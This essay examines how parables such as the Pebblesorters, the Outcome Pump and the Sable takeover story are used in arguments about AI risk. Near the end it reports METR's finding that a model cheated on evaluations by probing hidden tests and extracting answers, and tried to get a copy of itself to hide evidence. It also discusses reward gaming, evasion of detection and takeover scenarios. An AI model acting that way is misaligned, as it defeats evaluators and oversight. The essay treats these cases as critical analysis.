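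Another reader doubted that Barnett had anything better. Very advanced AI doesn't exist yet, and nobody has a working theory of how it will think. Barnett called his own view a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but the reader objected that it relied on intuition without an explicit model, and so amounted to "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". This is a fair point about forecasting, and it leaves everyone less certain. But later measurements can at least prove an extrapolated trend wrong. A forecaster who says that AI will be like a chimpanzee has to add a good deal before any observation could disprove the claim.

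The most persuasive defence is that the arguments exist and the analogies only help to explain them. The LessWrong commenter said that for every short comparison Yudkowsky posts, there is a very long post setout in detailed reasoning. He thought newcomers need something brief and memorable, doubted that anyone could write that without analogies, and asked Barnett for an example. Barnett hoped to produce a detailed model of his own later, but said he didn't need one to criticise how people use analogies.

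*Too Many Metaphors*, a LessWrong post by a student who thinks Yudkowsky overuses metaphor, gives a small example of an analogy clarifying a claim. The student explained the danger of misaligned AI to his father, who thought he meant bad people with powerful tools. It helped when the student said plainly that the AI itself might pursue goals that conflict with human values, and added that road builders don't hate the ants whose nest is in the way. He concluded that analogies work best when they support a precise concept rather than replace it. One commenter went further, saying that metaphors and parables had greatly helped him understand ideas that were completely new to him. These are only two people's experiences of understanding ideas better, and the ant analogy didn't show the father that the claim was true.

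This defence therefore works for a writer who has given the reasons somewhere, and for a reader who checks them. It can't protect a comparison whose model is wrong because, as another commenter put it, an analogy can illustrate a false idea well. Alfonso, who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, could explain his astronomy clearly by carrying a lamp around an apple.

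## When a story tests a premise

One story can refute a claim if the claim is strong enough. A single black swan, however rare, refutes the claim that all swans must be white, but it would not refute the claim that most swans are white.

A story used to test a premise is called a counterexample. It only has to describe a case where the premise should hold but doesn't, so it doesn't need to resemble real AI. Bostrom's sparrow fable, by contrast, supports its moral only if AI is like an owl in the relevant ways.

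### What an imagined case can refute

Imagining a black swan is weaker than finding one. It has no bearing on whether every swan alive today is white, because the imagined swan isn't alive today. How much an invented case can do depends on the claim:

- **"Intelligent minds must share our values."** One coherent imagined case refutes this.
- **"Every intelligent machine that anyone builds will share our values."** Only a real machine can refute this.
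- **"Intelligent machines will usually share our values."** Even one real machine isn't enough. Someone has to count.

The first claim is that every intelligent mind would necessarily come to share our values. Denying it requires only that there could be an intelligent mind that doesn't, which is the kind of modest conclusion that Govier and Ayers think parables can support.

### The pebble sorters as a counterexample

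In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky challenges the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to share our values. Most of the Pebblesorters believe their own version of this claim, "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps", and they have evidence. Their closest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only 2 or 3 and occasionally a stupid heap of 9, and fish make no heaps. Educated Pebblesorters also agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed.

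The Pebblesorters have their own thought experiment about what would have happened if Great Leader Biko, who proclaimed heaps of 91 correct, had built a self-improving machine to make as many of them as possible. They are sure that the machine would have become smart enough to see the mistake and rewritten its goal to favour heaps of 101 or 103.

The story gives two reasons to doubt the target. First, the Pebblesorters are a counterexample, since they have computers, philosophers and nuclear weapons, yet they think the only good reason to eat is to sort pebbles. Second, their reasoning about AI copies ours. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be kinder than people, because people grew kinder as they grew wiser, can see the same inference about heaps go wrong. The Pebblesorters' trend comes from one family of animals, and a machine needn't belong to that family. This second reason shows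 that an argument for the target is weak, not that the target is false. Yudkowsky ends the story before anyone switches on the AI, so readers never see it build a heap the Pebblesorters would consider wrong, such as one of 8 pebbles.

For the Pebblesorters to count as a counterexample, a reader has to grant that:

1. They are intelligent in the sense that the target uses.
2. They would still care only about heaps if they became much more intelligent and understood human values perfectly.
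3. Nothing in this description contradicts itself.

One commenter found it odd that the Pebblesorters, a species with computers, had never noticed the prime numbers. Another replied that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible. Most oddities don't matter, but this one would if it meant that the Pebblesorters were rather dim. Yudkowsky could fix it by giving them a more complicated rule for correct heaps, though readers might then fail to spot the rule.

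The word "sufficiently" also needs a definition. A defender of the target claim could say that the Pebblesorters just aren't intelligent enough. If "enough" means "enough to see that heaps don't matter", the claim is true by definition and no case could refute it. To make a claim about the world, the defender has to specify the level of intelligence in advance.

Most of the disagreement is about the second requirement. No human visits the Pebblesorters to explain kindness, so readers have to decide for themselves what would happen if one did.

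### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can object that Yudkowsky assumes without argument that his creatures are intelligent and care only about pebbles, when the dispute is about whether such a mind is possible.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon made a related complaint in 2021 about the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and answers it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon say that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence that could escape human control would be better than us at almost everything,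 presumably including ethics. But in the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon think that a mind with the wider kind of intelligence could reflect on its goal and see that it was bad.

Häggström replies that a mind needs a standard for judging a new goal, and its present goal is that standard. Biko's machine would evaluate rewriting itself by whether doing so would lead to more heaps of 91. It would lead to fewer, so the machine would leave its goal alone. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses the same reasoning to defend the orthogonality thesis. If you want your football team to win, Dung points out, then a change in that goal is bad judged by your present goal, because you might join the other team.

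Häggström illustrates the exceptions with a story of his own. A powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures one that cares only about making paperclips, and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal. If the paperclip AI refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip AI works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

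The captive AI is a counterexample to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but not to a weak one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, separates the two. The strong thesis says that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak thesis says only that more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. Yudkowsky needs only the weak thesis, because one environment in which clever creatures go on loving heaps is enough for his purpose.

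The realist still has a fair point. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a permanently fixed goal, which is part of what the realist denies.

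But moral realism alone doesn't save the target. Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true, and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent mind that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three, and the last is especially demanding. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes moral internalism as the view that moral judgments necessarily have some motivational force. But a motive can lose to a stronger one, so a Pebblesorter might feel a slight pull towards kindness and go on sorting. Dung also rejects the argument from realism and internalism, saying it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

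Real people provide some evidence here, since many of them know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites examples of highly intelligent people as a hint that intelligence doesn't strongly affect a person's ethics. A realist can answer that no human is intelligent enough to be a fair test, but would then have to say how much intelligence is enough.

Even the whole Tall Order would guarantee only that a superintelligence shared the true values, which may not be ours. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all available matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

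Someone who accepts all three claims will find the idea of superintelligent Pebblesorters self-contradictory, and the story gives them no reason to change their mind. Rejecting any of the claims removes that reason for calling the Pebblesorters impossible. I suspect many people who assume that a clever AI would be kind have never considered whether they believe all three claims, and the story is a good way to get them to do so.

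### Conceivable, buildable and likely

A story can be coherent and still describe something that nobody could build. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this is true of stories about minds that pursue a single goal, because the possible consequences of any plan multiply so fast that no physical computer could check them all. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and each remedy would create new problems. Replacing wood with metal, for example, keeps out termites but brings in rust. Animals cope because evolution gave them many partial values, such as hunger and fear, that often conflict but tell them what to pay attention to.

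Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence can't exist without values, it doesn't follow that those values have to be human. The Pebblesorters could have hunger, fear and curiosity like any other animal and still think heaps matter most.

His argument about language models is harder to rebut with the parable. These systems learn from human writing, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen thinks there is zero probability that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would propose human flesh as a raw material. That claim is about one kind of machine, and researchers can test it on real models but not with a tale about pebbles.

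The difference between "possible" and "likely" is easier to see with numbers. Ana and Ben are both 60% sure that any sufficiently intelligent mind must share our values. Ana thinks that if they're wrong, there is a 5% chance that the first very capable AI will have terrible goals. Ben thinks the chance is 90%. So Ana puts the overall risk at 0.4 × 5% = 2%, and Ben puts it at 0.4 × 90% = 36%.

Both of them read about the Pebblesorters and give up the guarantee completely. Ana's estimate rises to 5% and Ben's to 90%. The story multiplies each estimate by two and a half but does not help settle which of them is right. To settle that, they would have to look at how training shapes the goals of real systems.

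Häggström makes a similar calculation in words. The chance that the Moral Realism Tall Order is true lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero. He adds that people tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", which isn't what he means. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments for AI risk often treat what is possible as likely without justifying that step. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the idea that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he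 wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Real machines sometimes pursue the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Nobody can dismiss a real case as impossible, so it is better evidence than an invented one. But the tomato agent is a very simple system, and Thorstad thinks no existing example comes close to the kind of failure that would threaten humanity.

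Thorstad's own counterevidence has a similar limit. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One good answer shows that a model can give good answers, but not how often models do or whether a much more capable system would act on such answers.

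Still, a critic sometimes only needs to prove that something is possible. Anyone whose plan relies on a guarantee, as the Pebblesorters' does, has to rethink it once the guarantee is gone, even if the danger turns out to be small.

### Who believes what Mr. Humman believes?

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* targets a different claim, that nothing can be truly smarter than a human. Mr. Humman thinks that a species reaches the top tier of intelligence once it has language and abstract thought, and that even aliens a billion years older than us would be no smarter.

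The chess half of the story challenges his argument by comparing players of different strengths. Mr. Assi, the International Master, beats everyone in town while playing several games at once. If the argument fails for chess players, it can't prove that human intelligence is the limit either.

The counterexample doesn't refute a weaker version of Humman's idea. One commenter cited a 2020 paper by DeepMind researchers that compares games to spinning tops. More skilled strategies generally beat less skilled ones, but strategies at the same level can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so style does matter between equals. Another commenter pointed out that Humman is nowhere near Assi's equal.

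Many readers wondered who the story was for. One wrote that they saw dozens of arguments about AI risk every day, many by smart and well-informed critics of Yudkowsky, and that none involved doubt that anything could be smarter than a human. Those critics argued about questions such as how quickly AI could accelerate research, or whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Other readers found Humman so unpleasant that he seemed like a straw man, and expected anyone who shared his views to stop reading.

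Several replies under the story tried to show that such people exist:

- Simon Lermen linked to a post that he took to show people at DeepMind using comparative advantage as a reason to expect that AI will be fine. This is the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, and Humman misuses it to argue that Assi needs his chess advice. The critic answered that the post was a reasonable account of a period in which people and AI work side by side.
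- Another reader described a colleague who builds software with language models and, when warned about superintelligence, said, "I'd just pull the plug". When told that it would have planned for that, he suggested a nuclear bomb and then a sledgehammer.
- A third commenter reported that Garry Kasparov still believed in 1989 that machines would never completely surpass humans at chess.

None of these people holds exactly the premise that the story attacks. The colleague denies that being smarter than him would save a machine from a sledgehammer, but he doesn't deny that a machine could be smarter, and Kasparov was talking about only one game.

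The closest match was a reader in the same thread, who suspected that all minds above a certain threshold are equivalent in kind and differ only in efficiency, reliability and speed. On this view, an average person with pen, paper and perhaps billions of years could match any intellectual achievement. Someone replied that an immortal dog could likewise be trained to carry out the steps of a language model, but wouldn't understand what the model had worked out. Even if the reader is right about the threshold, a machine could still win just by being much faster.

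More serious opponents tend to hold a weaker premise. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess and other well-defined problems, but he expects diminishing returns in dealing with societies, markets and the weather, where nobody has enough reliable information to make accurate predictions. A story set in a chess club can't refute this, because he already agrees about chess.

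### Three conditions for a real test

**Someone must hold the premise.** The pebble story meets this condition fairly well. Müller and Cannon defended something close to its target in print, and Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes what seems to be an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI would also be more moral. The chess story meets the condition less well, at least as an answer to informed critics. An author can meet it by quoting a real opponent before the story starts.

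A story can test a premise only if the premise is general enough for one case to refute. "No mind can be smarter than a human" and "any sufficiently intelligent mind will share our values" are both general enough. Heylighen's claim about diminishing returns isn't, and neither is Thorstad's doubt that AI systems are likely to seek power on a catastrophic scale. A writer could invent a hundred power-hungry machines without refuting either. Answering them takes evidence about how often such things happen.

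**The outcome has support besides the author's word.** Authors can stipulate any set-up, but an opponent needs a reason to accept that the outcome could follow from it. For Assi's victories, the reason is the record of real chess games. For the Outcome Pump, it is the device's stated rules. The Pebblesorters story needs outside support, and Häggström's argument that a mind judges new goals by its present one provides some, though it won't satisfy a realist who accepts the whole Tall Order. The tiny robots that kill Humman and Tessa have no such support. Yudkowsky doesn't say who built them or why, so the ending gives a reader who doubts that a superintelligence would kill people no reason to change their mind.

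## When a story hides a premise

The tiny robots at the end of the chess story are easy to object to because Yudkowsky obviously just put them there. Other premises are harder to notice because they are part of the plot or the choice of characters. A reader can accept one of these by following the story, without thinking about it.

### Fictional evidence and good stories

Yudkowsky himself warned about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he complains that more than half the time he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong's page on the fallacy defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction.

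Few people who cite a film as evidence think it is true. Yudkowsky points out that viewers of the Terminator films didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, when the films' nuclear war was due. But when someone talks about building a very smart AI, people ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to suggest that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that the character didn't exist.

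He also thinks a story can't be a proper forecast, because "stories don't use probability distributions." To show what one would look like, he wrote a scene in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. The result is unreadable. An author has to pick one weapon and can't write "I don't know", and then has to pick hundreds of other details too. (Such details can make a story feel more likely when they can only make it less so, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.)

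Someone who asks whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has therefore picked out a specific future without most of the evidence needed to establish it. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If establishing that future takes 100 bits, about 98 of them are needed just to single it out from the others as worth discussing.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a related problem he calls good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He points out that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He suggests that anyone who believes in this bias should give more credence to boring hypotheses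 and less to dramatic ones. Bostrom didn't measure the bias, and he calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

### Whether parables escape these warnings

Yudkowsky published the Outcome Pump story in the same year as his warning, but the two aren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who cites *The Matrix* treats invented events as information about the future, while someone who writes a parable can use them to explain a general claim and then support that claim in plain prose. When a story serves only as a counterexample, its probability doesn't matter.

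But just as screenwriters pick events that will entertain, parable writers pick events that fit the moral. A story in which the Outcome Pump sends a strong, fast runner to rescue your mother, and she goes home with a cough, would have no moral, so nobody would repeat it. The wish stories people remember are mostly about wishes that went wrong, so you can't tell from them how often a wish would go wrong.

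Bostrom's example may also be out of date. He thought sudden extinction was too dull for films, but an AI that destroys humanity while turning the planet into paperclips has since become one of the best-known stories about AI. An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, asks whether this story is a good starting point for thinking about existential risk. It argues that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. It cites the worst climate scenarios, which may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a partial and confusing disaster is harder to fit into a short fable than a total one, so readers will hear less about it however likely it is.

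Some parables don't follow a single course of events. Bostrom leaves the sparrow fable unfinished, so he never says that the owl eats the sparrows. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the Mink story four times with different complications, which is a little closer to a forecast. But all four versions end badly for people, and a reader can't tell from them how likely a better ending is.

### The characters and the doubter

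The choice of characters determines what readers compare AI with. Yudkowsky says that people who start from *The Matrix* imagine a war between humans and robots and ask who will win, without asking how many different kinds of mind an AI could have. Similarly, people who have seen the cold, part-machine Borg of *Star Trek*, dressed in black leather, ask whether brain implants will turn people into Borg. They don't ask why a computer in someone's head would make that person less nice.

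Bostrom's owl fable has a similar effect. Once the story represents AI as an owl's egg, the obvious question is when to start taming it. Neither the elder nor Scronkfinkle asks whether the egg might hatch into something that isn't a predator. cowtrix complains that parables encourage people to anthropomorphise reality. This is a particular risk with AI because stories need characters, and characters usually want things.

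The Outcome Pump has no mind, which should avoid the problem, but Yudkowsky also calls it a genie. He describes three kinds of genies: those you can safely ask to do whatever you *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He says the pump is the second kind. The essay also opens with a wish from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tries to word wishes so that a malicious genie couldn't twist them. These references led one commenter to think the essay was about something "actively interested in subverting" your wishes. Another pointed out that the pump only resets time until it gets the right outcome, and the first reread the essay and agreed.

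Authors can also hide a premise by giving the opposing view to a character who can't defend it. The elder sparrow, for example, never suggests testing an owlet and sending it back if it bites, so Bostrom doesn't have to answer that argument. In the rocket dialogue, Alfonso thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, so readers expect him to be wrong about rockets as well. You can check a parable by giving that character the best opposing argument you know and seeing whether the story still leads to the same moral.

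The Outcome Pump story casts you as the person who loses. Yudkowsky has you specify your mother's distance from the centre of the building, though with a minute's thought you might have asked that her heart still be beating an hour later. He also decides which correction you try next and how it fails. He has a good answer to this complaint, which is that any short list of conditions would leave something out, but he gives it after the story, not in it.

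### Would the pump blow up the building?

One commenter under the essay argues that the explosion doesn't follow from the pump's rules, although it seems to. People get out of burning buildings alive far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out. The pump multiplies the ordinary chance of each outcome by the chance that it avoids a reset, so it will cause an explosion only if its setting favours explosions enough to make up for how rare they are.

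Much depends on the setting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is ordinarily a 1 in 10 chance that a firefighter carries your mother to a spot 20 metres from the centre, and a 1 in a million chance that the gas main explodes and throws her 100 metres.

- **Gentle setting.** The chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to her distance. The explosion then gets an advantage of only 5 to 1, and the rescue is still 20,000 times likelier.
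- **Steep setting.** Every extra 10 metres makes avoiding a reset ten times likelier. The explosion's advantage is now 100 million to 1, so it is 1,000 times likelier than the rescue.

Yudkowsky says only that a reset becomes less likely as your mother gets farther away, which fits both settings. His other example, a machine that spits out money, uses the gentle setting, because ten times the money makes avoiding a reset ten times as likely. He also doesn't say when the pump measures the distance. The commenter suggests having it check whether she is more than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, which would probably save her unless a rescue was very unlikely to begin with.

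Other commenters defended the story. One guessed that the pump works by selecting among tiny random physical events, and that a little extra heat in the right place would take less luck than a fire engine arriving five minutes early. This commenter thought the result would be close to what Yudkowsky describes, but couldn't prove it. Another replied that corrupting the pump's sensors or nudging a firefighter's brain might take even less luck, and added that if a machine picks from a bizarre range of outcomes, the problem is then with the machine rather than the wish.

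So the story works only if the device pushes its measure to an extreme, however unusual the means, and Yudkowsky leaves that premise out. The same premise matters for AI. A system that searches every possible plan for the highest score is much more likely to find something like the explosion than one that does what people usually do in a fire.

Yudkowsky gives some evidence for this premise outside the story. Some early biologists thought that if natural selection favored small populations, animals would limit their own breeding. When researchers tried this kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved to eat the young of their own species, especially young females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. The experiment shows that strong selection can produce results that experts overlooked, but it doesn't show how strongly any particular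 AI system selects.

### Three lessons from one fire

Readers who accept the explosion still have to decide what it teaches them about machines. People have drawn at least three lessons:

- A machine will not understand what people want.
- What people want is too complex to specify in a short instruction.
- A machine may understand what people want and not care.

The story fits the lesson about complexity best. The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand you or understand you and ignore you. But you shout "Get my mother out of the building!" and get something you obviously didn't mean, so it's easy to see why some readers thought the story was about misunderstanding.

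The difference became important once language models could answer such requests sensibly. By 2023 some people were saying that GPT-4 had proved Yudkowsky wrong, because giving an AI common sense had turned out to be fairly easy. MIRI's side usually replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to *care*.

Matthew Barnett, the critic of AI analogies, thought this reply left something out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he asks whether people can specify human values, and says he isn't accusing MIRI of expecting machines that couldn't understand them. A machine that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, you need a reliable way to find out how good any outcome is. MIRI called this the value identification problem and expected it to be hard, largely because human values are complex. Barnett argues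 that GPT-4 is well on the way to solving it about as well as an average person would, since it answers moral questions reasonably and generally does what he intends, even when that differs from what he literally said. He thinks the complexity of values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody could write them all out by hand.

Barnett collected evidence of what people at MIRI used to think. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who had written that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

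But Barnett also quotes a MIRI research agenda that supports the other side. In it, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might still not pursue them. Together, these sources suggest that MIRI expected trouble both with specifying human values and with getting a machine to adopt them.

Yudkowsky restarted the argument in May 2024 with a note denying that the parable is literally about an AI. Barnett replied under Yudkowsky's essay that if people had a function that reliably scored outcomes, they would only have to get an AI to maximise it, which is simpler than getting the AI to care about everything people value. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect scoring function wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal. He added that the function would have to exist physically, and that if it were a person pressing a button,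 the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic, because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and people could use simpler tools to help.

Another commenter supported Yudkowsky with an analogy about growing meat from stem cells. Suppose a scientist needs to change 500 genetic variants, and someone gives her a program that scores how well any genome would work. She knows what to put into the cells, but she still has no way to put it there. A different commenter objected that the analogy only works if nobody knows how to use an AI's knowledge of human values to direct its behaviour. This commenter thought there were now several plausible plans for doing so.

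Yudkowsky then restated the parable's point narrowly, as the claim that simple physical measures don't capture what people want. Barnett accepted this. He thought the essay had no clear thesis and so couldn't really be wrong, but said that people had long used it to help explain why alignment is hard, and that he was criticizing this larger case. If a parable's moral is this flexible, its defenders can always answer a critic who refutes one version by saying that the author meant another.

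One reviewer of Barnett's post rejected Yudkowsky's later account altogether, calling it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. The reviewer trusted a fresh reading over anyone's memory of what Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years earlier. This is a reasonable way to interpret an essay, but it doesn't help decide whether the three lessons are true of real machines.

### How much complexity matters

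Another commenter under the essay gave a fuller argument from complexity. Training gives an AI some goal, but nobody knows how to make training produce a particular one. Complicated goals rarely arise by chance, and human values are complicated, so an AI probably won't end up with them.

A reply pointed out that complexity adds very little here. If specifying a goal takes *N* yes-or-no choices, there are 2ᴺ possible goals of that length. Even a simple goal that takes only 20 choices has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of turning up by luck, which is already too unlikely to rely on. Complexity would matter more if developers had partial control over training, enough to settle 20 choices but not 2,000. So most of the argument depends on the premise that developers can't steer training. The Outcome Pump story doesn't support that premise, because you set the pump's goal yourself and it pursues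 exactly that goal.

It would take a different story to teach that a machine may understand what you want and not care. One commenter said such a machine would save your mother exactly as you wanted while you had power over it, but wouldn't save her at all once you didn't. That story has no botched rescue to warn you that something is wrong.

### What current AI systems show

Language models have made it hard to maintain that a machine won't understand what people want. A year after his post, Barnett wrote that these models usually do what the user meant, and don't follow instructions to the rigid and disastrous extremes that older thought experiments had imagined. He also quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

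The claim about complexity has held up better, at least in its literal form. A short, loosely worded request works because the model has already learned much of what people usually mean, so the request is only a small part of the specification. But anyone who took the parable to show that people couldn't get that much of human values into a machine should now be less confident.

Even when a model understands a request, it may not do what you asked. Commenters under the Outcome Pump essay found that GPT-4 kept producing rhymes when asked for a poem that didn't rhyme. A much weaker model, which developers hadn't tuned in the same way, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza on the first try. One commenter suspected that GPT-4's later training, in which people rate a model's answers, had taught it to play safe. Another thought GPT-4 wasn't smart enough. The first commenter reported that the success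 rate rose from zero to nearly half during 2024.

A more serious example comes from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate varies enormously with how METR counts these attempts:

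| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

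The cheating resembles the Outcome Pump in one way. The tests were supposed to show whether the model had solved a task, as distance was supposed to show whether your mother was safe. The model passed the tests without solving the task, which supports Yudkowsky's narrow point about simple measures.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that machines don't understand what people want. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that the task disallows, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI disclosed, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. It would have had no obvious reason to hide anything if it didn't know people would object.

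The results best fit the claim that a machine may understand and not care, but don't establish it. METR believes the prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so unclear instructions may explain some cases. The model may also have learned a fairly narrow habit of chasing test scores. Barnett was writing about earlier models and mostly about everyday requests, while METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol long software tasks. Both could be right if models do what people mean in ordinary conversation but cut corners when a hard task has a score.

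Better behaviour in future models wouldn't settle the matter either. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because this suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. Anyone who believes a machine may understand and not care should therefore say in advance what they would accept as evidence that it does care.

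## The dispute over the parables in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares never name any evidence that would change their minds. They also complain that the book offers parables where it should offer evidence. Barnett had already objected to AI analogies in 2024. The three have a stake, since their essay begins by noting that critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, but most of their objections are specific enough to check.

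### How the book uses stories

Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself fiction. One opening, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, introduces an imagined scene with the caveat that "of course nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable".

The fourth chapter argues that an AI won't have the motives its makers intended. Barnett and his colleagues count about 800 words in it of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth, and more than 1,400 words about Mink, the chatbot made by a fictional company called Galvanic. The book also uses Yudkowsky's example of an alien who studies human evolution and predicts that people will want to eat bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, when in fact they invented ice cream.

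The second of the book's three parts, chapters 7 to 9, tells how an AI called Sable might defeat humanity. Sable's makers set it many maths problems, and later a global pandemic spreads in several waves. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present this only as an example, since nobody can know how such a disaster would go. They also give Sable some abilities that the best models lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a 40-minute video version changed parts of the story to bring it closer to existing systems.

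### The argument without the aliens

Barnett and his colleagues say that the book doesn't clearly lay out its premises. The online supplement comes closer. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking red barns, but it might also like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the barn's owner. Any of these would get the barn painted. The argument runs roughly as follows:

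1. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and many different motives would produce the same behaviour in training.
2. So good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which motives an AI has.
3. Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour once the AI is much more capable or its surroundings change.
4. Very few of the motives that training could produce would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive and well.
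5. So if people build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will almost certainly want things that are disastrous for them.

Evolution is the main example for the first three steps. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but that once people had better technology, they invented Oreos and Doritos. The supplement adds that sperm and egg banks let people have hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone queues up to donate.

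Yudkowsky and Soares also polled Yudkowsky's Twitter followers on whether they would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children around the world. People have 46 chromosomes, so this would spread as many genes as having about 21,700 children. Of the more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9% declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the followers aren't a representative sample and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

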